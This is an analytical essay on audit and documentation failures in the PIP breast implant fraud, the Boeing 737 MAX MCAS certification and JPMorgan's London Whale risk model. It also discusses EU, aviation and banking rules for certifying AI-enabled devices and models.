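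However, PIP didn't falsify its records of Nusil purchases. These showed a steep fall from 2002 and no purchases in 2004, when the company made about 20,000 of the implants. At an assumed 300 grams each, those implants would have needed about six tonnes of gel. Anyone who compared the purchases with the production figures could have asked where the gel came from.

TÜV Rheinland replied that the comparison was much harder than it sounds. PIP bought many raw materials, including other Nusil products, and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to identify the right gel and the right implants, then allow for cancelled orders and stock from earlier years. That is a fair objection to expecting auditors to notice a 10% shortfall, but a much weaker one for a year with no gel purchases. The appeal court also pointed out that TÜV Rheinland could simply have asked the supplier how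 much it had delivered.

The German and French cases differ on what the auditors checked. The German case went to the EU court with a finding that TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. The French appeal court found that the auditors had checked the purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009. Some of the auditors told criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

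### When an assessor has to look further

The EU ruling in case C-219/15 arose from a lawsuit by Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that inspecting delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the directive required of a notified body.

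The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. The directive allowed these checks and gave the notified body much discretion over whether to make them. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court reasoned that a notified body couldn't do its job if it were free to ignore such evidence. It also held that the procedure exists to protect patients, but that national law determines when they can claim damages.

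This rule has a gap, because the evidence that should prompt an assessor to read the business records may be in those records. Schmitt lost in June 2017, when the German court found no sign of non-compliance that should have alerted TÜV Rheinland.

French courts took ten years to reach a different answer, in several overlapping cases.

| Date | Court | Decision on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
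| July 2015 | Appeal court | Not liable |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Annulled the 2015 ruling and sent the case to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in a separate case | Liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable, but only for September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Confirmed the breach of duty in the Aix-en-Provence case, and sent the damages to Lyon for a new decision |

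After the 2015 ruling, Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported TÜV Rheinland's position that it was responsible only for inspecting the manufacturing process, not the implants. The 2018 ruling rejected a narrow reading of the notified body's duties. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the court treated the failure to review PIP's raw-material records as negligent.

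In 2023, the Cour de cassation accepted the appeal court's finding that the gap between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly. It was therefore the kind of evidence described in C-219/15, and it justified an unannounced visit. The appeal court thought such a visit would necessarily have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew about an audit.

The French courts could hold the auditors responsible for what the purchasing department's records plainly showed because the auditors had checked that department. By this reasoning, an auditor who never opened the records would have been responsible for less, which gives auditors a reason not to look. The law can remove that incentive only by requiring them to examine the records.

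The patients also had to prove their claims with records. In February 2021, the appeal court admitted 13,456 claims and rejected 6,205. The rejected claimants' documents did not establish that they had received the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The 2023 ruling overturned the damages because of a contradiction about dates. The appeal court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for certified implants from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the first audit that should have uncovered it was in November 2004.

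### What the 2017 regulation changed

The EU replaced the directive with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021. The regulation requires notified bodies to use several powers that were optional under the directive and that TÜV Rheinland hadn't used.

| Check | 1993 directive | 2017 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Regular audits | "Periodically" | At least once every 12 months |
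| Unannounced audits | Allowed | At least once every five years, at random times |
| Testing of products | Allowed during unannounced visits | Required for a sample from the factory or the market at unannounced audits |
| Quantities of materials | No specific rule | For class III devices, a comparison of materials with finished devices where appropriate |

The last rule describes almost exactly the check that would have caught PIP. The regulation also requires closer review of technical files. The notified body examines the file for every class III device. For most devices in the middle classes, IIa and IIb, it examines a sample of files chosen to represent groups of similar products.

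PIP's fraud lasted almost seven and a half years, so the five-year rule would have guaranteed at least one surprise visit. PIP might have responded by hiding the gel all the time, but that would have been much harder to sustain than clearing it away before a handful of scheduled visits, and it would probably have required more employees to keep quiet.

The EU may soon relax these rules. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing unannounced audits only "for-cause" and making surveillance audits less frequent, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission issues proposal to simplify medical devices regulations* (2025). Certificates now last at most five years, but the UK government notes that most would have no time limit under the proposal. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, writes that, according to an evaluation, the current framework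 has caused unnecessary costs and delayed patients' access to devices. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, argues that notified bodies could still arrive unannounced when they had a real need to, and would spend less time on routine tasks that add little to safety.

The notified bodies disagree, and warned in an open letter that the reform would largely abolish unannounced checks of production. *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from TÜV Rheinland's association, TÜV-Verband, predicts that defects will often come to light only after someone becomes suspicious or a patient is hurt. Notified bodies earn fees from audits, and the statement also says the reform threatens their finances. But the PIP case supports their warning about unannounced checks. If surprise visits require a reason, auditors have to notice one, and TÜV Rheinland's auditors didn't notice a year without gel.

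The reform is not yet law. The European Parliament's public health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

### Reviewing the file of an AI device

A program that looks for disease on X-rays is also a medical device, and notified bodies have certified such programs for years. Germany's notified bodies wrote a questionnaire for reviewing them, which their European association later adopted. It covers the product's intended purpose, data collection, labelling, training, testing and monitoring after release. The table applies some of its main subjects to an invented program that warns radiologists about collapsed lungs.

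| Subject | What a useful file would contain |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Which patients and X-ray machines the program is for, and what the radiologist does with a warning |
| Data | Which hospitals supplied the images, and why the manufacturer excluded some |
| Labels | Who decided which lungs had collapsed, their qualifications, and how they settled disagreements |
| Testing | Results for patients whose images played no part in training |
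| After release | How the manufacturer will notice that new images differ from the training data |

The notified bodies consider a device that keeps learning from patients after release certifiable only if the manufacturer can keep it within the limits that the file describes and the tests cover. Otherwise, the device in use would soon differ from the one that was certified, much as PIP's implants did.

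An assessor can answer most of the questionnaire by reading, but has to know what to ask to find some faults. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without, who most need the warning. A file that gave only the overall score of 0.87 would have been accurate but badly misleading. An assessor could discover the problem by asking for separate results for the two groups or by running the model on untreated patients.

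Software also makes PIP's kind of substitution easier, because a manufacturer can replace a model without moving any physical materials. A surprise visit to an office might reveal little, so the power to sample products from the market is more useful. The notified body could take the copy running in a hospital, compare its hash with the one recorded at certification, and repeat some of the tests in the file.

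The notified body could also count materials. Suppose a file says that three radiologists each labelled 50,000 images. At one minute per image, that is 2,500 hours of work in total, which should have left contracts, invoices and time-stamped entries in the labelling software. Matching records held by the radiologists and the hospitals would be hard to fabricate, and the notified body can request them directly.

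### Device law and the AI Act

The EU AI Act will add requirements to this review. An AI device is high-risk under the Act if the device rules require a notified body to assess it, and Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that this applies to the vast majority of AI devices.

In June 2025, the EU's device regulators and its AI Board published joint guidance (MDCG 2025-6) on how the AI Act and medical device law fit together. Manufacturers can keep a single technical file that covers both laws. The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, so manufacturers don't need two separate approvals. It uses its Annex VII powers to examine data and, if necessary, the model.

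The guidance predates the July 2026 amendments, so its dates are no longer current. But Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, says the single procedure remains.

The amendments could have removed most of these duties. In December 2025 the Commission proposed that the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices, though it would still have had to take them into account when writing further device rules. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the member states decided in May 2026 to keep devices fully within the Act. Manufacturers were disappointed, and the association MedTech Europe says in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it had wanted a single route through device law.

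The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where a product law already provides equivalent protection. The Commission must specify the products and duties concerned, and it must not lower the level of protection. This could spare manufacturers some duplicate work, such as describing the same risk-management process twice. But equivalence will be hard to judge for subjects such as bias in training data, which device law doesn't cover in the same detail.

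No notified body has yet assessed a device under the AI Act. Team-NB expects that designation might start in early 2027. The duties begin in August 2028, so notified bodies would have less than two years to be designated and to assess every AI device that needs it. The association warns of bottlenecks and a "failed implementation". It has an interest in easier designation rules, but it is hard to dispute that the time is short.

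### What the public can see

The technical file is confidential, so doctors who want to judge an AI device have to rely on what the manufacturer, regulators and researchers publish. Several studies have examined how much information is public.

*Artificial Intelligence in Radiology: 100 Commercially Available Products and Their Scientific Evidence* (van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2021) found no peer-reviewed research on 64 of 100 radiology programs on sale in Europe. All 100 had the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. Antonissen and colleagues repeated the search for 173 products in a 2025 study, which covered papers published up to March 2023.

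| | 2020 search | 2023 search |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| With peer-reviewed research | 36% | 66% |
| With research on effects beyond diagnostic accuracy | 18% | 31% |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Papers that followed patients forward in time | 19% | 16% |

The first two percentages improved a lot, so the figure people still quote, 64 products without evidence, is out of date. The quality of the research changed less. More than half the papers were still connected to the vendor, and the small declines in the last two rows could be due to chance. "Beyond diagnostic accuracy" includes effects on doctors' decisions and patients' health. A program can find more collapsed lungs in a test without helping anyone, for example if radiologists ignore its warnings.

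In *A Trustworthy AI Reality-Check* (2024), Fehr and colleagues searched peer-reviewed papers, vendors' websites and the EU's device database for information about 14 class IIb radiology products. They asked 55 questions about each product and gave one point for full information and half a point for partial information. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%. Information about training data and the limits of safe use was often missing. The sample was small, but it included every product of that type and risk class that the researchers could find.

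The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for nearly every AI device it authorises. Most devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer normally writes the summary for this route.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined the summaries for 691 devices that the FDA had cleared up to July 2023. Of these summaries, 46.7% omitted the study design, 53.3% omitted the size of the training data, and 95.5% omitted demographic information. Only 7.7% of the devices reported evidence from prospective studies, which recruit patients before observing the results. Another 2025 study, *Evaluating Transparency in AI/ML Model Characteristics for FDA-Reviewed Medical Devices*, scored 1,012 summaries on 17 items.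 The average score was 3.3, and scores had risen by only about 0.9 points since the FDA published guidance on good practice in 2021.

These figures cover only what was published, so they don't measure how thorough the reviews were. The FDA's reviewers see the whole submission, including test reports and correspondence that the summary omits, and they can ask for more. If a summary doesn't mention the patients' ages, the manufacturer may have tested the device carefully on every age group, or nobody may have tested it on children. The reviewer can find out which is true, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the device has to ask the manufacturer.

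The European public usually gets even less from the approval process. The 2017 regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and class III devices. Most AI software belongs to neither group, so a hospital can learn that a notified body certified a program but not what evidence the body reviewed. A new breast implant would need such a summary, but PIP could have written one too, and would presumably have named the approved gel rather than the one it used.

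## The Boeing 737 MAX safety assessment

PIP deliberately used a gel that its design file didn't describe. Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX also didn't match the finished plane, because the company made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful without repeating the safety analysis. The software contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, which killed 346 people.

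When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, the software, called MCAS, pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. Two investigations examined how MCAS won approval. Specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities spent two weeks reading Boeing's certification documents for the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, drew on about 600,000 pages of records.

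### How documents certify an aircraft

No test programme is long enough to observe a failure that should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, so certification relies heavily on written analysis. The manufacturer first lists the ways each function could fail and rates how bad the result would be. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly engineers must develop the software. The manufacturer then argues in the system safety assessment that the finished design meets these targets.

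| Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Software level under DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |

DO-178C is the aviation industry's standard for software on aircraft. At levels A to C, engineers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they must be able to trace any piece of code back to its requirement. An auditor can therefore pick a line of code at random and ask why it exists, which most AI documentation doesn't allow.

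But the links start from the requirement, which may itself be unsafe. Suppose a requirement lets MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, the code contains 2.5, and a test confirms 2.5. The trace would be complete even if the safety engineers had only analysed a movement of 0.6 degrees. Finding that mismatch requires another link, from the requirement back to the safety assessment.

ARP4754A, a companion standard that Boeing had chosen to follow, covers the development of whole aircraft and their systems. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some of Boeing's requirements were not traceable. Boeing also kept its assumptions, such as how quickly pilots would react, in separate documents, and the reviewers saw no obvious process for checking that the assumptions stayed valid as the design changed.

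### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing originally intended MCAS to activate only at high speed, in conditions that airline passengers rarely experience. A Boeing design document from July 2015 limited it to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and roughly quadrupled the limit to 2.5 degrees.

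According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved just over 1 degree. MCAS would reach the old limit in about two seconds and the new one in about nine, so raising the limit left a slow pilot with much more to correct.

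Boeing analysed the effects of failures using Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of any revision after C. An auditor could have found this gap without understanding aerodynamics, by comparing the revision in the safety assessment with the one on the aircraft.

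Boeing did not revise the assessment for low speeds because it considered high speed the critical case. It also concluded that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time. A separate analysis of sensor faults covered only the worst combination, in which one sensor failed and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated this combination catastrophic, so it didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore missed the danger of a single false reading, which was enough to trigger MCAS because the software used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time.

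Some of the arithmetic was also questionable. The target probability for an MCAS failure rated hazardous was 1 in 10 million. Boeing's analysis assumed a 1 in 1,000 probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range, and multiplied this by the probability that the system would fail. The system could therefore fail as often as 1 time in 10,000 and still meet the target. The reviewers thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was intended for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

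### Review by the manufacturer's own staff

US law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve documents on the agency's behalf. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's authorised organisation, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

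The FAA initially kept the authority to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated approval of it to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

Other countries also delegate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review didn't object to the practice itself. A manufacturer's engineers usually know the product better than a regulator's do. For example, one of Boeing's authorised engineers asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, an adviser to the authorised engineers asked what would happen if the sensor gave faulty data, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. This was wrong, as a simulator test with a false sensor reading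 could have shown.

These engineers needed a way to take such concerns outside the company. Boeing's procedures required them to try to resolve a problem internally before involving the FAA, and the reviewers found signs of "undue pressure" on them. The FAA could have delegated routine approvals and reviewed any document about a substantially changed system itself, but someone at the FAA would have had to know about the change.

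### Who knew about the change

The table combines the two investigations with press accounts of a 2020 timeline by the US transport department's inspector general.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing, which didn't tell the FAA |
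| May–June 2013 | Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS externally as an addition to an older system, Speed Trim | The staff involved, and an authorised engineer who approved the plan |
| 30 March 2016, 8:00 am | The programme's leaders approved the more powerful MCAS | Senior Boeing managers |
| 30 March 2016, 11:16 am | Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign |
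| Certification flight tests | FAA staff observed the expanded MCAS | FAA flight-test staff, but not key certification engineers or those approving pilot training |
| January 2019 | The FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS | FAA engineers, more than two months after the first crash |

The FAA therefore had information about the change, but it didn't reach the people who most needed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reported the inspector general's finding that Boeing submitted no certification documents detailing the increase in power. According to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, the official who approved removing MCAS from the manual believed it was still as originally designed.

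The documents the FAA did receive would have been hard for even a diligent reader to follow. Many were revisions of files for the previous 737 model, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA staff could not have learned from these documents which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 "issue papers" on difficult or unusual features of the aircraft, but none was specifically about MCAS.

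Boeing denied hiding MCAS. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that employees had repeatedly described the system to regulators by name and as "new", and had told the FAA many times that it now worked at low speeds. It also pointed out that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in flight. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed MCAS but objected to how it had done so. A June 2013 Boeing email summarising a May staff meeting about Speed Trim warned that emphasising a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud in 2022.

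The FAA's draft review, written after the first crash, found gaps in the information from Boeing but no "noncompliances". It also found that an independent reviewer could not have assessed the safety document effectively on its own. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General later agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but found that the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. An auditor who checked only whether both parties had followed the procedure could have reported no problems with the MAX.

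Repeating the tests doesn't remove every problem either. Boeing's engineering simulator didn't reproduce the force that pilots need to turn the manual stabiliser wheel. After the crashes, investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### What the flight recorders contributed

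Boeing's documents contained predictions about pilots and sensors, while the flight data recorders showed what happened. The recorders stored the stabiliser's position and the readings from both sensors. They also recorded the stabiliser's automatic movements separately from those the pilots commanded, so investigators could trace the pilots' struggle against the automatic system second by second.

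On the Lion Air flight, one sensor gave readings that were far too high. This set off a stall warning and produced false airspeed and altitude displays, and MCAS began to activate once the pilots retracted the flaps. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counts more than 20 activations. The pilots repeatedly pulled the nose back up until they lost control. The flight recorder data contradicted Boeing's assumption that repeated activations were no worse than one. The recorder also held data from the aircraft's previous flight, on which another crew had faced the same fault, switched off the electric stabiliser controls and landed safely. Investigators could therefore compare how two crews responded to the same fault, which they could not have done from design documents.

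Flight recorders are good evidence partly because regulators decide in advance what data the recorders must capture. US rules list at least 88 kinds of data for modern airliners, including airspeed, control positions and engine power. A manufacturer can record more but can't leave out a listed measurement that might embarrass it. The recorder also has to survive a crash, so its memory unit must withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C.

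Who controls the recorders is just as important. Under the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation and controls the recorders. The manufacturer can advise but doesn't decide what to release. Ethiopia sent the recorders from its crash to France's accident investigation bureau, which extracted the data. AI agents have no comparable mandatory recorder. After a road crash, the carmaker may be the only party that holds the data.

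This system has drawbacks. Annex 13 restricts what participants in an investigation may disclose, so the Joint Authorities Technical Review had limited access to some information. Investigators also needed emails and interviews to learn why Boeing used a single sensor or what an FAA official believed, because recorders don't capture this. The data is also useful only if someone acts on it. In the two weeks after the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin and the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, but neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, and the MAX kept flying until the second crash four months later.

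Boeing later redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the new version would not activate repeatedly.

### Europe's rules for machine learning in aircraft

Engineers can't trace a neural network in the way DO-178C requires, because no particular parameter implements a requirement such as "recognise a runway in rain". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed "learning assurance", which links requirements to the data and the training process. EASA publishes its guidance in a series of concept papers, and the second issue covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, including systems that EASA describes as taking decisions automatically under human oversight.

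The table applies the main stages to an invented camera system that finds runways.

| Stage | What the developer documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Where and when the system is supposed to work | Daylight approaches, in rain but not snow |
| Data | Requirements for the data, their origin and labels, and evidence that they cover those conditions | The number of images for each kind of runway and weather |
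| Training | The model's design, the training settings and the reasons for them | Which version of the data the engineers used |
| Trained model | Results on data kept out of training | How often it misses a runway when the sun is low |
| Installed model | Evidence that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer | The same test images run before and after installation |

The first and last rows address weaknesses that the MAX exposed. If the system were meant to work in snow as well, the developer would have to change the description of the operating conditions, and an assessor could then ask for matching images and tests. The final comparison helps establish that the tested model is the one on the aircraft.

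In its guidance, EASA also asks for recordings of the system in use. The operator uses some for routine monitoring, to notice if performance gets worse, and investigators use others after an accident. For the runway system, investigators would want to know what the camera captured, what the model output and what the pilots did next. A recording of the model's output alone wouldn't show whether an error came from the camera or the model.

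EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, among other subjects, according to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*. EASA presents the proposal as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, which sets the requirements for technical files and logs for high-risk systems. Aviation will apply such requirements through its own safety rules.

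A second proposal, planned for 2026, is supposed to adapt the general specifications to particular fields of aviation. EASA has also consulted on a third issue of the concept paper, which it says adds reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still called both NPA 2025-07 and the third issue proposals, so the documents and recordings that manufacturers will have to provide could still change.

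## JPMorgan's risk model and the rules on bank model documentation

In 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new method for measuring trading risk, but the spreadsheets used to carry it out came to contain a formula the method's designer hadn't intended. The bank lost about $6 billion on the trades whose risk it was measuring. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), the bank's own report partly blamed the spreadsheet error.

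Banks had formal rules for checking models long before anyone regulated AI. US regulators rewrote their rules in April 2026 and left out the newest kinds of AI.

### How a bank checks its models

Banks use models to approve loans, value investments and estimate how much they could lose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. It became the standard American account of how to control these models. "Model risk" is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a faulty model, or on a sound model used for the wrong purpose.

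A bank starts with an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry gives the model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible and the dates of past and planned checks. Completeness matters because nobody will schedule a check of a model that isn't on the list.

Each model also needs documentation that lets "parties unfamiliar with a model" understand how it works, its limits and its main assumptions. The regulators recognised that developers who know a model well may see little point in writing this down, and they told banks to give developers incentives to document it.

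Validation is the bank's own test of whether the model works. Under SR 11-7, validators should generally be people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result. They review the reasoning behind the model, check that the working version matches the design, and compare its predictions with what happened. The developer is an important source of information but can't be their only one.

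Finally, internal auditors examine the whole process. They check that the inventory is accurate and complete, that validations took place on time, and that model owners met the documentation standards, but they don't repeat the validation. Much of their evidence therefore consists of records of other people's checks. An internal auditor might well find no problem with a thorough report by a validator who never opened the spreadsheet.

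### A new model halves the reported risk

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. By early 2012 it held very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Other traders called the man responsible for these positions the "London Whale".

The office measured its risk with value at risk (VaR), an amount that losses should rarely exceed. JPMorgan used a 95% confidence level, so a portfolio with a one-day VaR of $66 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in 20. VaR does not measure how much more the portfolio could lose on those days.

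In January 2012, the office's growing VaR pushed the whole bank over its limit for four days, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, the March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The new model took effect at the end of that month and cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The investigators concluded that the change ended the breach and allowed the traders to take substantially more risk.

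JPMorgan first reported the office's VaR for the first quarter of 2012 as $67 million. It then went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. The office had lost at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year, according to the Senate report.

The traders had good reason to want the new model quickly. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes a passage from JPMorgan's task force report about an email of 23 January 2012, in which a trader told the model's designer, who reported to him, to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the reviewers worked faster as a result.

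### Dividing by the sum

The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next. One step calculated relative changes in hazard rates, which measure how likely a borrower is to default. The designer meant the spreadsheet to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide the result by their average, but it divided by their sum.

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every change. The table shows the effect on five days of invented rates.

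| Day | Rate | Change | Divided by the average (intended) | Divided by the sum (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1.10% | +0.10 | +9.5% | +4.8% |
| 3 | 0.99% | −0.11 | −10.5% | −5.3% |
| 4 | 1.05% | +0.06 | +5.9% | +2.9% |
| 5 | 1.00% | −0.05 | −4.9% | −2.4% |
| Volatility (standard deviation) | | | 8.1% | 4.0% |

Suppose a portfolio loses $1 million for each 1% rise in the rate. If changes in the rate follow a bell curve, the portfolio's 95% VaR is 1.645 times the volatility, or about $13.3 million. The error would reduce it to $6.6 million.

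A reader would have no reason to suspect an error in the last column, because every change has the right sign and the change that should be largest still is.

The office's VaR also fell by half when it adopted the new model, but the formula error may not explain the fall. The office had wanted a new model because it considered the old one too cautious, so it intended some reduction. JPMorgan's task force thought the error probably halved the measured volatility, but couldn't determine how much this lowered VaR, whether it affected every instrument, or when the error entered the spreadsheet.

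The formula was not the only cause of the losses. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Managers had other evidence that the positions were dangerous but didn't act on it in time.

### The checks that passed and the one that would have failed

The model had a designer, a written method and formal approval from a separate group of reviewers. The reviewers had noticed the manual spreadsheets and called the process "error prone", but they approved the model with a plan for the office to automate the calculations later. They also required only limited back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with actual results.

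The simplest check of the running model would have been to enter two rates and compare the result with a hand calculation. For the first two days in the table, the spreadsheet should return 9.5%, so a result of 4.8% would have revealed the mistake within minutes, even to someone with no knowledge of derivatives.

The error may have entered the spreadsheet after the approval. The task force found that staff changed formulas and code frequently and without enough control. A correct result from this check in January would therefore have been weak evidence that the spreadsheet was still correct in March, unless someone had locked it or repeated the test after each change.

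Back-testing should also have given a warning, though less directly. If VaR is half what it should be and daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed it on about one day in five instead of one in 20. In a quarter with 60 trading days, that means about 12 such losses instead of three. The hand calculation wouldn't have depended on the prices the traders put on their positions, but back-testing relies on the record of daily losses, which was based partly on those prices. JPMorgan later lost confidence in them and cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million.

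The reviewers could also have compared the new model with the old one. SR 11-7 told banks to investigate when two models disagree, and to test an adjusted model and its predecessor against actual results. A reviewer could have asked the designer how much of the $66 million reduction came from each cause, such as better data or a different assumption about how prices move together. Any part the designer couldn't explain would have been a reason to inspect the formulas.

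Regulators issued SR 11-7 more than nine months before JPMorgan approved the model, and much of it applies to what went wrong. They warned that spreadsheets were "particularly prone to model risk". They wanted banks to log every change to a model's code and let only approved people make changes. They also observed that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

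On 14 January 2013, the bank and its parent company agreed to consent orders with the OCC and the Federal Reserve. According to a JPMorgan Chase filing, many of the changes the orders required matched recommendations from the company's own task force.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

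In 2011, the regulators wrote: "Without adequate documentation, model risk assessment and management will be ineffective." The new version reads "Adequate documentation helps to support effective model risk management", followed by one sentence of examples, such as keeping track of recommendations. It also omits the three paragraphs on who should document what.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
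|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it | "Adequate", with no required level of detail |
| Inventory | A firm-wide list, with suggested contents for each entry | Enough information to understand the models' risks |
| Validators | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Rigour matters more than organisational structure, but critics of a model still need enough independence to be objective |
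| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its purpose and how often it changes |
| Changes to code | Only by approved people, with a log of every change | No specific advice |
| Spreadsheets | A particular source of model risk | Simple arithmetic in spreadsheets doesn't count as a model |
| Models from vendors | The vendor should supply evidence of how it developed and tested the model | The bank should understand and monitor the model, though it may not receive the code, data or method |

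JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model under the new definition, because it applied statistical theory to produce an estimate. But the faulty step was a subtraction and a division, so a bank could now list its VaR model in the inventory and treat the spreadsheet that prepares the inputs as simple arithmetic outside the guidance. That would be a poor reading, since the spreadsheet is part of how the model works, but it is easier to adopt now than it was under the 2011 text.

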